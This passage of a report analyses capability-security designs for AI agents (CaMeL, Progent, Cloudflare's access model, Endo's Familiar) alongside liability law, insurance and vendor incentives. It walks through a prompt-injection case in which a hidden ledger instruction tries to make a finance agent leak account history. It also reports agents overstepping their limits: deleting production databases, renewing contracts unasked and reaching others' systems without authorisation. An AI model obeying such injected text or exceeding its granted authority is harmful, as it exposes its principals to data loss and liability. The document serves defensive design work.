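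The researchers left the security policy empty in all these tests, partly because writing one would have meant "arbitrary choices among many possibilities". Without a policy, CaMeL stops attackers from adding steps, but not from changing the data used in a legitimate step. The tests therefore measured the downsides of only partial protection. A company that also wanted to protect that data would have to make the policy choices itself.

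### Who writes what

| System | What the model writes | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | A Scala program for each step | The shared library, typed tools for each area of work, and which data is secret |
| Progent | A policy for each task, and changes to it | General rules, and decisions on requests for more access |
| AgentCap | Tool calls, each with a stated purpose | A policy for each area of work, including which sources to trust |
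| CaMeL | A Python plan for each task | Descriptions of tool outputs, and a security policy |

In all four systems, the model writes the code or tool calls for each task. Most of what people write covers a whole area of work and can be reused. Many programmers had to learn Joe-E's rules, whereas one policy author could serve every agent in a department. The model, if it is a strong one, has therefore taken over most of the programming.

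Models have taken over much less of the work of specifying what to protect than of writing code. Someone still has to know that a payment's recipient needs protecting and that a comment field in a database is not trustworthy. Joe-E required the same kind of judgement from its programmers. Progent delegates part of this judgement to a model, but the model's rules interfered with more harmless tasks than AgentCap's hand-written rules did.

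A policy is also harder to check than the code that runs under it. If a model writes code that uses a capability the code does not have, the compiler reports the error and the model tries again. A policy that is too strict makes a task fail, and somebody notices, but a policy that is too generous causes no visible problem until an attacker exploits it. Policy authors therefore get many complaints about missing permissions and few signs that they have granted too much, which pushes them towards granting more.

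## Do agent vendors and buyers have reason to pay for capability security?

Capability-secure agents need policies, typed tools and task contracts. A company will usually pay for these only if it would otherwise bear the loss when an agent misuses its authority, or if customers will pay more for an agent that can't.

### Who bears the loss

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of a company's invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

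In the United States, the company would probably have to honour the contract. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), nearly every state has a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. The standard summary of American agency law also treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. OpenAI likewise writes in its guide that the person or organisation that deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI has an interest in that answer, but it matches the law as Dickinson Wright describes it.

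Contracts also shift losses to customers. Commercial terms that Meta introduced on 30 October 2026 make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business that disagrees has no option but to stop using Meta's products commercially. JPMorgan likewise leaves individual customers with the losses that their own AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

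The EU is moving some of the loss to sellers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software and AI systems as products. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says courts can consider weak cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective, and that a hacker's involvement does not reduce the seller's liability, which could matter for prompt injection.

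But the directive doesn't cover most of the damage that agents at work are likely to cause. Only people can claim, not companies, and ActuIA points out that lost money doesn't count. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company (Salangsang 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). A European company in the same position could not claim under the directive. EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

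### Who would pay to prevent it

Capability security for agents would require work from employers, tool providers and model vendors. Employers would write policies and decide which data needs protection, tool providers would replace broad tools with narrow ones, and model vendors would have to sell agents that stop more often to ask for access. Employers have the clearest reason to do their part because they usually bear the loss from a security failure. Tool providers would spend money mainly to protect other companies.

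Model vendors have reasons to prefer broad access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, warns that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable. It notes that one of the main attractions of agents is recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. Such work is awkward if permissions expire after each task. Some developers direct users to directories of vetted tools but still let them add their own. OpenAI warns security managers that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools.

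A vendor that restricted its agent more than its rivals did would therefore risk losing customers to them, particularly since restricted agents completed fewer tasks in several of the tests described earlier. This is an inference, because vendors don't appear to have published figures on how many customers they lose to extra permission requests.

The result resembles the deadlock over CHERI but is easier to break because a company that runs its own agents and tools can change both at once.

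### What vendors and industry bodies recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's June brief recommends sandboxes, limits on tools and data, classifiers that detect attacks, and human approval for serious actions. It also suggests that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. None of these measures requires capabilities for specific resources. For example, an email agent can be limited to approved recipients by restricting its account's permissions.

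Developers already ship some of these controls, including one-time access to sensitive information and a "logged out" mode in which the agent has no user credentials. The brief also describes CaMeL as a design that gives deterministic guarantees. It lists permissions that end with the task as an open research question, and PORTICO implements such permissions.

OpenAI's August guide goes further by proposing a token for each task, linked to the user who requested it and the software running the agent. The agent's software would exchange that token for short-lived credentials, each intended for a specific resource and action, without exposing them to the model. These credentials are much like capabilities, but the service that receives one is also supposed to check who is acting, for whom and in what role, so the scheme narrows an identity's permissions instead of replacing them. OpenAI names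 no company that has built the whole arrangement.

The most detailed proposal comes from Cloudflare, which sells security services on its large internet network. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the ledgers.

1. Before the agent starts, the system issues a credential that lasts ten minutes. It covers the processor's report, the two ledgers, a way to contact the processor's support staff, and one output to the finance team's channel.
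2. The agent requests the report. Because the report is confidential, the system holds it back until it has cut off access to the processor and its support desk. It then gives the report to the agent.
3. The agent reads the hidden instruction, which tells it to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries, and the system refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the support desk directly, a separate network control blocks that too.
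4. The agent posts its result. The output tool accepts only a status and some totals, with no free text, and always posts to the same channel.

Silverlock calls the second step the Trust Ratchet. A task loses permissions after it reads protected data and cannot regain them, even if a person approves.

Silverlock uses "capability" for any permission. The system checks each request against the agent's identity, its task and what the task has already read, so the model is closer to the central policy Smalley wanted than to a KeyKOS key. The output tool is an exception. It can reach only one channel, so an agent that holds it cannot be persuaded to post elsewhere.

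Cloudflare's model also looks for excessive permissions, which policy authors rarely hear about. It logs the permissions each task uses and proposes removing those that many successful runs never needed. A person has to review the proposal because an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

Silverlock presents all this as a reference architecture and names no customer that uses it. Most of the credential handling could use existing OAuth standards, but the Trust Ratchet and the coordination between controls have no standard yet. The model also doesn't cover an agent that serves several people with different permissions, such as one in a shared workspace. Silverlock says Cloudflare is "not comfortable" claiming anyone can build that end to end today.

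The Endo project is the only one of the four to give agents specific references. Its demonstration for agents is called Familiar. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, an entry in the project's issue tracker, the developer kriskowal proposed an agent that starts with little more than the ability to store names for objects, exchange messages with the user, and ask for capabilities. It would have to request even the web address and credential it needs to contact its language model. When the model writes code, the agent would make a request to run it, which the user would see.

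This follows the object-capability model closely, but users could face many requests and learn to ignore them. Silverlock cites Windows, which once asked users to confirm so many routine changes that they stopped reading the prompts.

Kris Kowal, Familiar's technical lead, raised another difficulty in a Hacker News thread. Once a bot has a capability, he wrote, nothing stops it from passing the capability to others, so developers must build in a way to revoke it from the start. Redell's forwarding objects would provide one. Kowal also advises designers to assume that all the bots in a network share everything they have received. Familiar has no known users outside the project.

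### Do the new pressures reward capabilities?

In 2026, agents that AI developers were running themselves reached other organisations' systems without authorisation, and two lawsuits against OpenAI followed. The vendors were also the operators, so they had a reason to contain their own tests, but that is a different job from limiting what a customer's agent can do with the customer's mailbox.

The table lists the main sources of outside pressure. Its legal entries come from Dickinson Wright, Legal 500 and, for Italy, Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The insurance entry comes from a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

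| Pressure | Position in late 2026 | What would satisfy it | Does it favour capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate bill | Senators Hawley and Murphy announced it on 1 October | Agents that don't break into other people's systems | No, network limits would also work |
| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive | The state is seeking a temporary injunction | Safety measures that a third party has approved | No, any approved measure would do |
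| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December | A product secure enough not to count as defective | A little, since capabilities limit damage after an attack, but so do sandboxes |
| Italy's Decree 160/2026 | In force since 30 September | Required safeguards and human oversight for high-risk systems | No |
| Specialist AI insurance | A few policies with low limits | Good results when insurers simulate errors | Only if capabilities improve those results |
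| Buyers' security reviews | OpenAI recommends them | Threat assessments and past security audits | No |

Audits may even favour conventional accounts. OpenAI tells managers that they should be able to say, after an incident, on whose authority the agent acted. A log organised by user, agent and task records this directly. A capability that has passed through several agents shows what its holder can do, but not necessarily how the holder got it, unless something recorded each transfer.

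Insurance could eventually do more than legislation to encourage better controls, because insurers can charge less to customers who have them. Insurers often test an AI system before covering it, and brokers told the Journal that insurers could require particular safeguards. So far the cover is too small to have much influence. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, while insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers could face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars or more.

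Most insured AI risk is also in ordinary policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. The broker Aon puts the share above 90%, according to the same Hindustan Times article. An insurer that has not considered AI is unlikely to charge a company less for restricting its agents.

That is starting to change, mostly through exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering others for agents. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she gains if they need better evidence, but Verisk's exclusions support her point.

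The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) found exclusions less common in cyber policies. A company attacked by a rogue agent can probably still claim on its own cyber policy, but the agent's operator may struggle to claim. If so, operators have a growing reason to control their agents, though not to choose capabilities over other controls.

From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will cover small American businesses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. To claim, a business will probably have to show what authority the agent had. A list of its capabilities would show this, but so would a record of its permissions. The broader the agent's permissions, the harder it may be to argue that it exceeded them. If an agent with full access to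 a mailbox forwards everything to a stranger, it has arguably stayed within its permissions, much as Hardy's compiler did.

### Cheaper controls and the evidence of demand

Sandboxes give companies much of the protection they want without new tools. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three existing agents, including the open-source OpenClaw, in separate gVisor sandboxes. gVisor gives each container a substitute for the Linux kernel, much as Starnix does on Fuchsia. *Taming the AI Agents*, a developer's blog post, describes a home-made sandbox whose first goal was to make commands "look identical to native bash". The agent inside can see its workspace but not the developer's documents or login keys.

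A sandbox doesn't help much when the danger lies in a service the agent is supposed to use. An agent that needs to send email can still send the wrong email from inside a sandbox such as gVisor. Companies can reduce that risk with short-lived credentials, approvals for unusual actions and a limited list of recipients, all of which work with their existing accounts. A capability design would have to offer enough extra protection to justify rebuilding the tools.

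There is good evidence that people want some control over agents. Perot and Chen wrote their guide because so many people had asked whether gVisor worked with OpenClaw. Insurers are developing products for losses that agents cause, and cyber insurers were already revising their policies in August, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

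There is very little evidence that buyers want capabilities in particular. None of the four proposals names a paying customer, and other controls would also satisfy the laws and policies in the table. The closest precedent is MetaMask, which had its users' money to protect.

Agents that make payments create a similar danger. A customer whose bank won't cover an agent's mistakes would benefit from letting the agent pay only one bill, up to a set amount, instead of giving it access to the account. But only the bank can offer that restriction, and it has less reason to build it when its customers bear the losses.
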